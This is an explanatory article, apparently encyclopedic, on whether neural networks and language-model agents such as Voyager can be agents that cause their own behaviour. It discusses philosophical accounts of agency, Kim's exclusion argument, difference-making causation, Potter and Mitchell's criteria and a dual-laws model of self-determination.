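# Whether neural networks can be agents that determine their own behaviour

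## What the question asks, and which system it is about

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another through adjustable connections. Such networks write software, drive cars and hold conversations, and engineers routinely call the programs that contain them "agents". In the stronger sense used in philosophy, agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to undergoing events or passing them on, so an agent is itself a source of what it does. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether a neural network could be an agent in this sense. Some hold that a network, or a program containing one, can determine its own behaviour. Others attribute the behaviour entirely to the people who designed the network, wrote its training data or typed in a request.

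### Acts and happenings

A person who raises a hand to greet a friend does something, but if a magnetic pulse to her brain raises the same hand, the movement happens to her. Wong (2025) introduces the contrast with these examples in *Interrogating artificial agency* and extends it to thought, where reasoning one's way to a solution is an act but having one come to mind unprompted during a daydream is not. The two hand movements may look the same to an onlooker, so the difference has to lie in where the movement comes from.

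Wong also separates a question about behaviour (was this movement an exercise of agency?) from a question about the system (can this thing act at all?). Nobody doubts that healthy adults can act, so philosophers have worked almost entirely on the question about behaviour. For infants, insects and neural networks, the question about the system has to come first, because a system's behaviour can be an act only if the system is capable of acting.

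To answer "yes" is to claim that some of what a neural network produces is its own doing, in the way that a greeting is the doing of the person who gives it. This requires more than having effects, since volcanoes destroy villages and detergent removes stains, but no one thinks that either acts. Other people may still have contributed to what the network does, just as parents and teachers shape a child who nonetheless acts. To answer "no" is to claim that the network only passes on the effects of other causes, even if its behaviour is intricate, useful, dangerous or unforeseen.

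Computer scientists have mostly avoided the issue. Wong points out that Russell and Norvig, in their standard textbook, define artificial intelligence as the study of agents but never defend the premise that artificial systems are agents. The 1995 edition defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it. A thermostat qualifies because it senses a room's temperature and switches a heater. Most people would hesitate to class it with the person waving. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a harder case. It swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a new direction, and it tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so on balance it moves towards the food. Both cases are good tests for any proposed criterion of agency, which seems too weak if it admits the thermostat and needs a justification if it excludes the bacterium.

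### How a neural network works

Each unit in a network receives numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple fixed function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is another adjustable number, and a is the unit's activation, which it passes to other units. A common choice for f gives zero when the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Large networks have billions of weights. The weights stay in storage between uses, but the activations exist only while the network processes an input.

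Training sets the weights. In training by error correction, the network produces an output for an example whose right answer is known, and the training program measures the error L. The program then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect L, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training by reward (reinforcement learning) doesn't need right answers. The network produces outputs, a scorer such as a game, a software test or a human rater scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In both kinds of training, people choose the error measure or the reward.

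The network's wiring also matters. In a feedforward network, activations run once from input to output, and processing one input does not affect how the network processes the next. In a recurrent network, some activations return as inputs at the following step, so the network's present state depends partly on its own past: hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ), where h is the state, x is the new input, and W and U are two sets of weights. Most current language models are feedforward within a single step, but the surrounding program adds each new token to the text and feeds the longer text back in. This creates a loop through the text, in which the model's output becomes part of its next input.

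Most deployed models have frozen weights, so conversations don't change them. Such a model can still answer differently late in a conversation, since everything said earlier is part of its input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing role for this kind of learning during use. It defines a language-model agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that writes the prompts, calls tools, stores information and repeats the cycle. It also defines agents in general as things that adapt their way of acting to feedback from the world, which an agent with frozen weights has to do without changing those weights.

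### Four candidates for the agent

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, a game without a fixed end in which players gather materials and craft tools. Voyager runs on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which the researchers could access only by sending prompts and receiving text. The program first has GPT-4 propose a task based on the player's belongings, surroundings and record of successes and failures. It then uses a separate prompt to have GPT-4 write code for the task. The program runs the code in the game and includes error messages and reports from the game in the next prompt. It uses another prompt to have GPT-4 judge whether the task succeeded. The program saves working code in a skill library for reuse, and after four failed rounds it moves on to a different task. In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3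 times as many as rival language-model agents, although only one run in three got as far as diamond tools.

Suppose Voyager crafts a stone pickaxe. If something acted, there are four candidates for what it was.

One candidate is the weights of GPT-4. They hold what GPT-4 learned in training about English, programming and Minecraft, and nothing would happen without them. But the weights are a list of numbers that stays the same throughout the game and does nothing until a computer runs it.

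A running instance is one run of the model on one prompt, with its activations and the text generated so far. Something is at least happening during a run, but Voyager's instances are very short-lived. To save tokens, Wang and colleagues sent a fresh prompt each time instead of continuing a conversation. The instance that proposes the pickaxe ends before another writes the code, and a third checks the result. If the agent is the instance, then Voyager is a series of short-lived agents, and it is unclear whether any of them made the pickaxe.

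People who chat with a language model often have a character in mind, the assistant with a name and a manner that the model's text portrays. In Voyager this candidate splits into two characters, a mentor that the model portrays and a player that has the goal. The prompt for choosing tasks instructs GPT-4 to act as a "mentor", and it also contains the line "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible". "My" refers to the player, whom the mentor advises. The player is not a human being, and the harness fills in its situation automatically.

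The remaining candidate is the whole program, with GPT-4 as one component. It lasts for the entire game, accumulates skills, and affects what input it receives next. Wang and colleagues tested it with parts removed or replaced. Replacing GPT-4's proposed tasks with random ones cut the number of items found by 93 percent, and removing the self-check cut it by 73 percent. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when the older GPT-3.5 did. Its competence evidently depends on how the parts are arranged as well as on the language model. This doesn't establish agency, since ordinary machines also depend on their parts. The program's boundary is unclear too, because its skills can be copied to another program in a way that is hard to imagine for a person's skills. When the researchers gave Voyager's skill library to a rival program, AutoGPT, it completed three of four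 new tasks at least once, having previously completed none.

So the whole program learned during the game, but the weights did not. Whether the system had a goal depends on which character, if any, we take seriously. If only the whole program qualifies as an agent, the neural network is part of an agent, roughly as a region of the brain is part of a person. That would be a substantive result about networks, but a more modest one than the claim that GPT-4 acts.

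### Beliefs and desires, or something less

The traditional account of what makes something an agent starts with human beings who act for reasons. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), took an action to be intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, one that the agent can answer by giving reasons. Donald Davidson added, against Anscombe, that the reasons are causes. On his view, which became the standard theory of action, a person acts when a desire (or some other favourable attitude) and a belief about how to satisfy it cause their behaviour in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" excludes cases such as Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip slips. The climber's desire and belief cause the man's fall, but the climber does not drop him on purpose.

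A network could meet this standard only if it had states that were about the world in their own right. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that no current system has such states, because its symbols, like marks on a map, get their meaning only from people. This view fits programs whose rules an engineer wrote by hand, but it fits trained networks less easily because no one writes their internal states. Longin asserts that it holds for trained networks without examining any.

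Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers who begin with human intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds of action. Infants and most animals do things, whether or not they have beliefs. Wong reports that the philosopher Tyler Burge counts even some single-celled organisms as agents because their behaviour is coordinated and comes from the whole organism rather than from one of its subsystems.

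Accounts of minimal agency do not require beliefs and desires. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed three criteria: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes them as progressively demanding. Interactivity means that the system and its surroundings affect each other. Autonomy, in their sense, is the ability to change state without a direct prompt from outside. Adaptability is the ability to change the rules for those state changes through interaction. The thermostat is only interactive, because it switches when the temperature changes and always by the same rule. The bacterium has some version of all three, because it tumbles spontaneously even in uniform surroundings and adjusts its sensitivity to the background level of food. Voyager, taken as a whole program, does too, because it goes on to a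 new task without waiting for an instruction and its stored code alters how it responds later. GPT-4's weights have none of the three, because nothing alters them during play.

Anyone who thinks the bacterium acts and Voyager does not needs a further condition. One proposal is the enactive definition of agency, which requires an agent to sustain itself and act by norms that arise from doing so. Longin thinks even rigid rule-following programs satisfy a definition of this type, and he considers this a defect because the definition then puts every AI system in the same class. The definition's proponents doubt that machines satisfy it at all. The two sides disagree about whether a goal that a programmer supplies can count as the system's own norm.

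### Agency by degrees

Longin's remedy is a scale from minimal agency to Davidson's theory, with other kinds of agency in between. Others use several scales. Leonard Dung, in Fourie's summary, describes agency by goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, of which intentionality is closest to the standard theory. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) do not require human-like mental states for agency. They rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy (how much a system does without outside direction), efficacy (how much it can change its environment, weighted by how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. Their examples are a program that plays the board game Go, a chatbot, a language model with tools such as a web browser, and a driverless car.

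| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car leads on autonomy but trails both language models on generality, so the systems can't be put in a single ranking. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. Their ratings therefore describe something close to the whole program in its setting, rather than the weights.

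The scales work well for their purpose, which is deciding how much oversight a system needs, but they are an awkward measure of whether a system acts. Voyager, confined to a simulated world, could score at most 3 for efficacy. It would score higher if someone connected it to an equally capable robot, even though the way it arrives at what it does would not change. A prisoner can do less than a free person but is no less an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also state that a thing with no goal is not an agent, so someone must still decide what counts as having a goal.

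Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that the philosopher Jeff Sebo, speaking at a Montreal symposium, distinguished minimal agency, intentional agency (which adds beliefs, desires and intentions) and rational agency (which adds reflection on them). Sebo advised asking which capacities matter for the purpose at hand rather than pressing for a yes-or-no answer. He also warned against holding machines to stricter standards than humans, since biology and upbringing shape humans too. That warning is fair, but distinguishing these levels does not settle whether a given network has reached the lowest one.

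### Neighbouring questions, and the criteria

Agency is different from intelligence, which is skill at solving problems. Wong notes that some animals act without advanced reasoning, though he doubts that a system could reason in the full sense without a kind of mental agency. Agency also differs from consciousness, which is having experiences. Some philosophers think agency requires consciousness, while functionalists look only at how a system processes information and makes decisions. Legal agency is the power to create or change rights and duties. Fourie explains that a corporation has this power and a newborn does not. Legal status is therefore a poor guide to which things can act in the sense discussed here. Moral responsibility requires more than acting. A dog that steals a sausage has acted, but few people think it deserves blame in the way an adult would.

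Observers cannot settle the question from behaviour alone, because people readily see agency in geometric shapes moving on a screen. Daniel Dennett would apply a stricter test, treating a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so captures patterns in its behaviour that other descriptions miss. For a thermostat, a description of what it is designed to do is enough. Wong replies that people would withdraw even a careful attribution if they looked inside the system and found nothing to support it. But looking only at the inside risks mistaking the way humans happen to be built for a requirement on every agent. Wong concludes that an inquiry has to draw on both behaviour and internal structure.

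Philosophers and scientists have proposed criteria for agency that draw on several features to different degrees. Self-maintenance, which bacteria have, is the activity by which a system preserves the organisation it depends on. Another feature is that a system's goals are its own, regardless of what training or a prompt supplied. Responsiveness is a disposition to change behaviour when its consequences, or the reasons for it, change. Choice requires alternatives, and it figures in Christian List's conditions for free will. Representation requires internal states that stand for things, can be wrong about them, and guide the system in their role as representations. Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive states and using that monitoring to control them. Causal self-determination comes before all of these, because it concerns whether the system causes its behaviour at all, or whether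 outside causes and the system's separate parts fully account for it. Some philosophers think that only agent causation, in which the agent as a whole brings about the action, would be enough for causal self-determination.

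## Whether a whole system can cause its own behaviour

A falling leaf has no causal self-determination, because outside causes, gravity and the wind, fully account for its path. *Naturalising Agent Causation* (Potter and Mitchell, 2022) distinguishes three ways to argue that a more complicated system, as a whole, doesn't cause its own behaviour either. External determinism attributes the behaviour entirely to the environment, horizontal reductionism to some component inside the system, and vertical reductionism to all of the system's smallest physical constituents together. If Voyager crafts a stone pickaxe, an external determinist would point to the prompts and the state of the game, a horizontal reductionist to a particular call to GPT-4, and a vertical reductionist to the electric charges in the computers.

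### Agents and events

When a stone breaks a window, philosophers usually take the cause to be an event, the stone's striking the glass. Event-causal theories of action follow the same pattern. In Davidson's theory, for example, a person's desires and beliefs cause her action. Defenders of agent causation hold that the person, who lasts through time, causes the action, rather than something that happens in her. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid thought that only a being with power over its own will could be a cause in the strict sense. Roderick Chisholm revived the idea in the twentieth, arguing that a free action begins with the agent and does not result from an earlier event.

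The philosopher Helen Steward defends a related view in *Action as Downward Causation* (2017). She argues that a person's desires and intentions are only properties of the person, so the fact that they cause something doesn't mean that the person causes it. If desires and intentions do all the causing, the person becomes "a mere place" in which events occur. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent.

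An event-causal theorist can reply that the agent hasn't disappeared. On this view, a stone that breaks a window by striking it still breaks the window, and a person might act in the same way, by having desires that cause her movements. Steward answers that people differ from stones in having two-way powers, an idea she takes from the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus in an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine. Copper sulphate has a one-way power to dissolve in water, because once it is in water it can't do anything else, whereas a person who can raise her arm could also refrain in the same conditions. Using a two-way power settles something that was open until that moment. Steward allows that her hungry cat may be bound to eat, but she doubts that anything fixed in advance which bowl it would start with or exactly how it would chew. Her account therefore requires indeterminism, which a later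 section examines as a condition of choice.

Steward counts many animals as agents, perhaps even spiders. She does not strictly require agents to be alive, but thinks that all the agents we know of so far are. She gives a washing machine as an example of a thing whose parts dictate its behaviour.

An engineer can print out every activation between a neural network's input and output and never find an agent among them. This is weak evidence about networks in particular, because a complete recording of someone's neurons would not contain an extra item called the person either. Steward agrees that there is no extra item. If an agent had to set off its own neural activity by some earlier input, that input would be either more neural activity, which raises the same question again, or a push from an immaterial soul. She proposes instead that acting is a whole animal's control over its own parts.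 A swimmer coordinates her limbs and breathing, slows down behind someone in her lane, and gets out if the fire alarm rings. Habit can control the stroke, but something has to coordinate the swimmer's subsystems when the unexpected happens. Steward thinks the animal as a whole does this, and she calls it downward causation.

### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim argued that downward causation is impossible, or at least redundant. His argument concerns any higher-level state M that depends on a lower-level physical state P. Suppose M is Voyager's plan to make a stone pickaxe, P is the electrical state of the computers at that moment, and E is the electrical signal that carries out the move in the game. The usual form of the argument has five premises.

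1. M supervenes on P. The plan cannot change unless something in the electrical state changes, and the electrical state is enough to fix the plan.
2. M is not the same thing as P. Other electrical states, in other computers, could realise the same plan.
3. Every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. So something physical, here P, is enough to produce E.
4. If an effect has a sufficient cause, nothing else that occurs at the same time also causes it, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two bullets hit a man at once and either would have killed him.
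5. M and P do not overdetermine E. They are not independent like the two bullets, since the plan exists only because the electrical state does.

It follows that M does not cause E. The plan is an epiphenomenon, something that accompanies the real cause without contributing to the effect.

None of the premises is about silicon, training or programming. Kim's main target was the human mind, and if the argument succeeds against Voyager's plan, it succeeds equally against the plans of the person watching Voyager play. It therefore doesn't support the common view that people determine their behaviour and networks don't. One could avoid the argument's conclusion by rejecting the second premise and saying that the plan is identical to the electrical state, but then the plan would cause E only in the same sense as the charges do.

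Steward tries to show that the base does not fully account for what the whole does. She borrows the neuropsychologist Roger Sperry's example of a wheel that carries its molecules along as it rolls downhill. Kim would answer that the molecules, arranged in the shape of a wheel, account for the rolling. Steward asks how they came to be arranged that way. Molecules don't spontaneously form wheels. A wheelwright wanted a wheel and made one, so to explain where these molecules are, we have to mention wheels and plans as well as molecules.

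The philosopher John Heil, however, thinks such cases involve downward explanation but no downward causation, because mentioning the wheel is only a way of mentioning all its interacting parts at once (quoted in *Mental Causation and Metaphysical Gloss*, Psychiatry at the Margins). Steward herself concedes that it is hard to see how an animal could cause something without this reducing to its parts causing it, according to the abstract of her chapter *Agency, Substance Causation, and Top-Down Causation* (Steward 2012).

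The reasoning her reply uses to defend large-scale causes would also, awkwardly, give much of the credit for a network's behaviour to the people who chose its error measure. A network's billions of weights have their values because those values lowered an error or raised a score, so an explanation of the weights has to mention what the whole network was producing. In that respect the weights resemble the molecules in the wheel. But the wheelwright is not part of the wheel, just as the people who chose the error measure are usually not part of the network.

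### Causes that make a difference

A different reply is to question what Kim means by a cause. In his argument, a cause is something sufficient for its effect. The difference-making account also requires that the effect would not have happened without the cause. Christian List and Peter Menzies developed this account into an answer to the exclusion argument, and Potter and Mitchell rely on a version of it.

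A very small network is enough to show how it works. Five units, each either on (1) or off (0), feed an output unit through weights of 1. The output unit's adjustable number b is −2.5, and it fires when the total is positive:

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 2.5 > 0

The output unit fires when at least three of the five units are on. Suppose the actual pattern is 1,1,1,0,0 and the output unit fires. That exact pattern was sufficient, but the output did not depend on it. Of the 32 possible patterns, 16 have at least three units on, so fifteen others, such as 0,0,1,1,1, would also have made the output unit fire. Even among the five patterns that differ from the actual one in a single unit, two would have made it fire. In all 16 patterns with fewer than three units on, it does not fire. The output therefore depends on whether at least three units are on, rather than on the exact pattern.

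If causes are difference-makers, Kim's third and fourth premises no longer combine to exclude "at least three on" as a cause. The exact pattern is sufficient for the output, as the third premise requires, but being sufficient doesn't make it the kind of cause that could exclude another. Potter and Mitchell find the same structure in brains. A neuron fires when enough charge arrives within a short time, and in most neurons the exact timing of each incoming pulse is lost. Many different patterns of pulses have the same effect, so the effect depends on what they have in common.

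The reply has limits. A follower of Kim could say that "at least three on" only loosely describes sixteen exact patterns, so it doesn't compete with them as a cause. That seems right, but the defender only needs a true answer to the question of what the output depended on. More seriously, the example doesn't count against horizontal reductionism or show that the network as a whole causes the output. When exactly three units are on, switching off any one of them would switch off the output, so each of the three also makes a difference.

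Making a difference is also not enough to make something an agent, because a thermostat makes a difference too. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch. Countless arrangements of the strip's molecules would produce the same bend, so whether the heater comes on depends on whether the room is below the set temperature, not on the position of each molecule. Digital computers are designed to work the same way, since a logic gate treats a whole range of voltages as a 1. The difference-making reply removes a general reason for thinking that nothing larger than a particle ever causes anything, but it leaves open what separates a system that acts from a switch.

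### Eight criteria for a whole that acts

Potter and Mitchell propose eight criteria. They say each is necessary, and that together they describe a system that causes its own behaviour without a soul or any break in the laws of physics. They test the criteria only on organisms, though they state that agents need not be living things. The table's verdicts on networks are inferences from their definitions. The classifier is a feedforward network that labels photographs, the recurrent network has many connections among its units, and Voyager is the language-model agent. All three have frozen weights.

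| Criterion | Organisms (Potter and Mitchell's verdict) | Classifier (inferred) | Recurrent network (inferred) | Voyager (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Persistence | Yes, by constant renewal | Passive only | Partly | Partly |
| Endogenous activity | Yes | No | Yes, while running | Yes, while running |
| Holistic integration | Yes, even in bacteria | Weak | Strong | Moderate |
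| Low-level indeterminacy | Yes, as in all matter | Yes, but hidden | Yes, but hidden | Yes, but hidden |
| Multiple realisability | Yes, argued from neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Historicity | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Agent-level normativity | Yes | No | No | Disputed |

**Thermodynamic autonomy** means having a physical boundary and doing work to stay out of equilibrium with the surroundings. A bacterium's membrane shelters it from most of what happens outside. Receptors in the membrane change shape when a chemical binds to them, which passes a signal inwards without any matter crossing. Voyager's text reports are comparable to these receptors, because they are its only source of information about the game. But Voyager does no work to maintain a boundary. The power company and the cooling system keep its computers going, and the same computers may be running other people's programs.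 A later section considers whether thermodynamic autonomy matters as much as its defenders claim.

**Persistence** is lasting long enough to have effects. Potter and Mitchell contrast a rock, which lasts because it is hard and inert, with an organism, which replaces its atoms while its pattern of activity continues. The classifier's stored weights last in the same way as the rock. In a running recurrent network, each state arises from the one before, so the pattern continues as the states change. Voyager's record of tasks and skills also seems to persist through changing parts, since it remains after every instance of GPT-4 that contributed to it has ended. However, both the recurrent network and Voyager's record depend on something outside them for their upkeep.

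**Endogenous activity** is activity that begins inside the system, so the environment influences the system's behaviour but does not determine it. As evidence, Potter and Mitchell cite the circuits that generate rhythms for walking and swimming, and brain scans in which task-specific activity typically amounts to only 1–2 percent of the background. The classifier has no endogenous activity, since it does nothing until it receives a photograph, which then determines the label. A recurrent network can easily have it. Three units in a ring, each copying its neighbour's last state, will pass a single "on" state around the ring for as long as the program runs, with no input. Voyager starts new tasks without being asked, but only because its harness repeats the cycle.

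**Holistic integration** is the reply to horizontal reductionism. In an integrated system, what each part does depends so much on the others that the system's behaviour can't be attributed to any one part. For example, biologists know the pathway from a bacterium's food receptors to the flagella that propel it, but the cell's metabolic state keeps altering how that pathway responds, so the same chemical signal can lead to different movements. Potter and Mitchell think the pathway looks like a self-contained cause of swimming only because experimenters hold everything else constant.

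The classifier's units combine their influences, but only in one direction, from input to output. A densely connected recurrent network comes much closer to causing its own behaviour as a whole, because its units keep constraining one another. Voyager is harder to judge. It does much worse without its self-check, which suggests that its parts depend on one another, although Potter and Mitchell's warning about experiments that hold other factors constant applies here too. Its skill library still worked when transferred to AutoGPT, which is better evidence that its parts are separable. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly contrasts language-model agents with brains, where the parts that predict are not functionally separate from those that control muscles, store memories and process sensory feedback. In Voyager, GPT-4 predicts while ordinary code stores the memory.

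**Low-level indeterminacy** means that the future is not fixed at the smallest physical scale. Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for what a physical system will do next, and Potter and Mitchell take this to allow larger structures to influence the outcome. If that is right, it applies to computer chips as much as to cells. Engineers design chips to suppress the effects of this randomness, but neurons also filter out much of the noise in their inputs. It is less clear why the criterion is necessary. The five-unit network is completely deterministic, yet whether at least three units are on still makes the difference to its output. The difference-making reply, if it works, therefore doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. Indeterminism may matter for choice, but that is a separate argument.

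**Multiple realisability** means that many small-scale patterns have the same large-scale effect, as in the five-unit network. All three networks have this feature, and so does the thermostat.

**Historicity** concerns why a system responds as it does. When food makes a bacterium swim, the food is the triggering cause. The bacterium has a mechanism that responds this way because its ancestors survived by doing so, and Potter and Mitchell call this history a structuring cause. They think it gives the food a meaning for the bacterium, roughly "good". Trained networks have structuring causes too. The classifier responds to whiskers as it does because responding that way reduced its errors in training. Potter and Mitchell usually describe a history of selection for survival, which the classifier lacks. But their summary gives survival and reproduction as an example of a selection criterion, which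 seems to leave room for others. Voyager has both GPT-4's training and a short history of its own, since it kept skills because they worked. This is an important advantage over the ordinary thermostat, which has only its designer's history.

**Agent-level normativity** requires that things be good or bad for the system as a whole. Natural selection works on whole organisms, so a signal of food matters to the bacterium but not to any one of its proteins. When an animal learns from reward, the animal feels the reward, not its neurons. By contrast, when the classifier mislabels a photograph, the mistake may be bad for its users but isn't bad for the classifier. Voyager records failures and changes its code in response, so a standard does at least guide the whole program. The section on goals discusses whether that standard belongs to Voyager or to the people who wrote its prompts.

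Potter and Mitchell use this last criterion to answer the problem of the disappearing agent. They argue that an intention can't cause anything by itself, because it can't exist without someone who has it. In their view, causation by all of an organism's beliefs, desires and intentions together, integrated and given meaning by its history, "just is agent causation". An event-causal theorist might accept this almost word for word but call it event causation with a very large cause. Potter and Mitchell provide a way to say when the whole, rather than some part of it, causes the behaviour, but they don't provide an agent over and above such states, which is what Reid and Chisholm wanted.

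Taken strictly, the criteria exclude all three networks, because every criterion is necessary and none of the networks has thermodynamic autonomy. But Potter and Mitchell also say that systems meet the criteria to varying degrees, and it is hard to hold both views firmly. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) keeps to the graded view, observing that a man who steals bread to feed his family has less control over his situation than one who steals for fun, but that both exercise some agency. On this view, the classifier ranks close to the thermostat, and Voyager ranks higher, mostly because of what the harness adds to the language model.

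### Mitchell on artificial intelligence

Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist and geneticist, has written about AI separately, though mainly about intelligence. In *Free Agents*, Mitchell (2023) argues that a system can't learn what causes what by passively receiving data. However often Y follows X, it can only be sure that X causes Y by preventing X and seeing whether Y still happens. He concludes that artificial general intelligence, meaning the ability to cope with new situations as animals do, "may have to be earned through the exercise of agency". He adds that such a system may need a body, though this could be a robot or a software entity acting in a simulated environment.

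That last concession matters more here than his remarks about what AI could not do, which concerned the systems of 2023. It suggests that Mitchell does not think agency requires a physical body. Voyager is software in a simulated environment, and it tests its code by running it and seeing what happens. Mitchell might not call that exercising agency, since a program can intervene in a game without meeting his other criteria. In *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, Mitchell (2025) interviewed Robert Yang, whose group builds similar agents by combining language models with separate control modules.

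Mitchell's remarks about life suggest the opposite. In *Kevin Mitchell on Free Will*, he said that living things have causal power as wholes, and that mostly what they make happen is themselves. The political scientist Mounk then asked him why a bacterium is not just like a calculator and a person like a laptop, more complex but no freer. Mitchell answered that organisms differ in how much the world pushes them around and how much they can push back. He suggested measuring this by how much information they integrate and how far ahead they plan. He admitted that this would not satisfy someone who worries that causes inside the organism compel it. Some language-model agents would do rather well by those two measures, which is a reason to think that the measures alone don't capture what he means by a living thing's causal power.

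### A system with two sets of laws

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, think such replies concede too much, because holistic integration, however thorough, is still only parts interacting with parts. In their view, a system determines itself only if its higher level has laws of its own, and they describe a mechanism that they believe would provide such laws.

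Ohmura and colleagues distinguish four levels of agency: goal-directedness, goal-switching, goal-generating and agent determinism. They say little about the first three, but judging by their names, a thermostat is goal-directed, and a programmable thermostat that changes from a day setting to a night setting switches goals. Voyager, which writes new tasks for itself in pursuit of a general aim it did not choose, arguably generates goals. At the fourth level, the system's behaviour follows partly from laws that belong to the agent, and Ohmura and colleagues take this to be what philosophers mean by free will.

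They begin with a mathematical version of Kim's worry. Let x be the lower-level state of a system and X a higher-level property that x fixes, so that X = b(x) for some function b. Suppose that X appears to influence what happens next:

xₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ, Xₜ)

Since X is only b(x), one can replace it:

xₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ, b(xₜ)) = p′(xₜ)

The new rule p′ contains only x, so Ohmura and colleagues conclude that X is an epiphenomenon. Their conclusion applies to the five-unit network, where "at least three on" is a function of the five units and the output can be fully explained without it. They reject the difference-making reply, at least in the form that tests for causes by intervening, because nobody can change "at least three on" while leaving all the units alone. A defender would say that a property can be left out of the equations and still be a cause. But suppose Ohmura and colleagues are right, and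 a real higher-level cause must be able to change while the base stays the same.

The proposed system requires several higher-level functions, each something like a small neural network whose weights determine what it does. An index sequence specifies how to combine them. For functions X and Y, the sequence XY means applying Y and then X, and YX means the reverse. A pair of sequences makes an equation, here XY = YX, which serves as the system's goal. The difference between the two sides for a given input d is the feedback error, and feedback control adjusts the weights until that error disappears.

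As a toy example, let X double its input d, and let Y add an adjustable number k, which starts at 3. Then XY gives 2(d + 3) = 2d + 6, YX gives 2d + 3, and the error is 3. Feedback control lowers k until it reaches 0, where XY and YX agree and the system comes to rest. Suppose the index sequences then change so that the goal becomes X = Y. X gives 2d and Y gives d, so any input except 0 produces an error again and the adjustments resume. This new activity begins without any change in the weights or the input at that moment, which is how an act starts according to Ohmura and colleagues.

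The index sequences change by their own rule, P, which takes the current sequences and other variables and produces the next sequences. They call this a dual-laws model because the lower level follows a continuous law, p, and the higher level follows the discrete law P. They say P plays the role of "I". Without P, the goal would never change, and by their reasoning the higher level would again be an epiphenomenon.

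None of the three networks in the table clearly fits the model. The classifier does not set goals while it runs, and the recurrent network does not have to. Voyager comes nearest, since GPT-4 writes a new task in discrete symbols and the harness keeps trying until a check succeeds or the attempts run out. But its tasks are not equations between its own functions, and it changes its code rather than its weights. An engineer could still build the model as described, and Ohmura and colleagues intend it to be buildable.

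### Where the index sequence is stored

The model depends on the claim that the index sequence is independent of the lower level. This seems obvious in the toy example, because one can change the goal from XY = YX to X = Y without changing k. But a working system has to store the sequence somewhere, such as in a computer's memory cells or the states of a brain's neurons. Call the physical state of that store m. The sequence c can't change unless m changes, so c is a function of m, say c = β(m).

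Ohmura and colleagues leave the store out of the base. If we put it in, along with whatever hardware carries out P and holds the other variables, and let m stand for all of this, the base is x and m together. Both change according to physical law:

(xₜ₊₁, mₜ₊₁) = q(xₜ, mₜ), with cₜ = β(mₜ)

This case has the same form as the one they classed as epiphenomenal. This base fixes the index sequence, and the sequence does not appear in the rule q. An engineer cannot change the sequence without changing this base, because that requires rewriting the memory. The sequence was independent of the weights, but the weights were only part of the machine. By their own standard, then, the index sequence is also an epiphenomenon.

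They could answer that hardware details don't matter when they make no difference to how the system functions, and they say something like this about the chemistry of living cells. The same sequence could be stored in magnetic memory or in neurons and have the same effect on the feedback error. This answer is reasonable, but it repeats the difference-making reply. It gives the index sequence the same causal standing as "at least three on", a standing they considered inadequate. They also compare index sequences to the code in DNA, and DNA is as physical as anything else in the cell.

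If the store stays outside the base, the independence is real but very easy to obtain. A few lines of code could add a counter to the toy example that switches between the two goals every hundred steps. The counter would follow its own discrete law, its changes would start new activity, and feedback control would move the system toward each new goal. Few people would say that the counter was the program's "I". Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet clear how a system would arrive at meaningful goals, and the counter example shows how much depends on that. Still, their model describes more exactly than most accounts of agent causation how a change of goal inside a system could start it acting.

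## Measuring how far a network determines its own states

A counter that switches a program between two goals every hundred steps needs no input, so its next state depends only on its present one. A relay that copies whatever signal arrives is at the other extreme. Neural networks usually fall in between, and several researchers have tried to measure how much a network's next state depends on its present one.

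### What a system adds to its input

Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues made an influential proposal in a working paper that they later published as *Autonomy* (2008). It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy before anyone looks, and a result that one can work out in advance has none. Let S be a system's present state, S′ its next state and E the state of its environment. The system's score is the conditional mutual information:

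I(S′; S | E) = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E)

H(S′ | E) is the uncertainty about the system's next state that remains once the environment is known. H(S′ | S, E) is the uncertainty that remains once the system's present state is known as well. The first minus the second is how much knowing the present state reduces the uncertainty.

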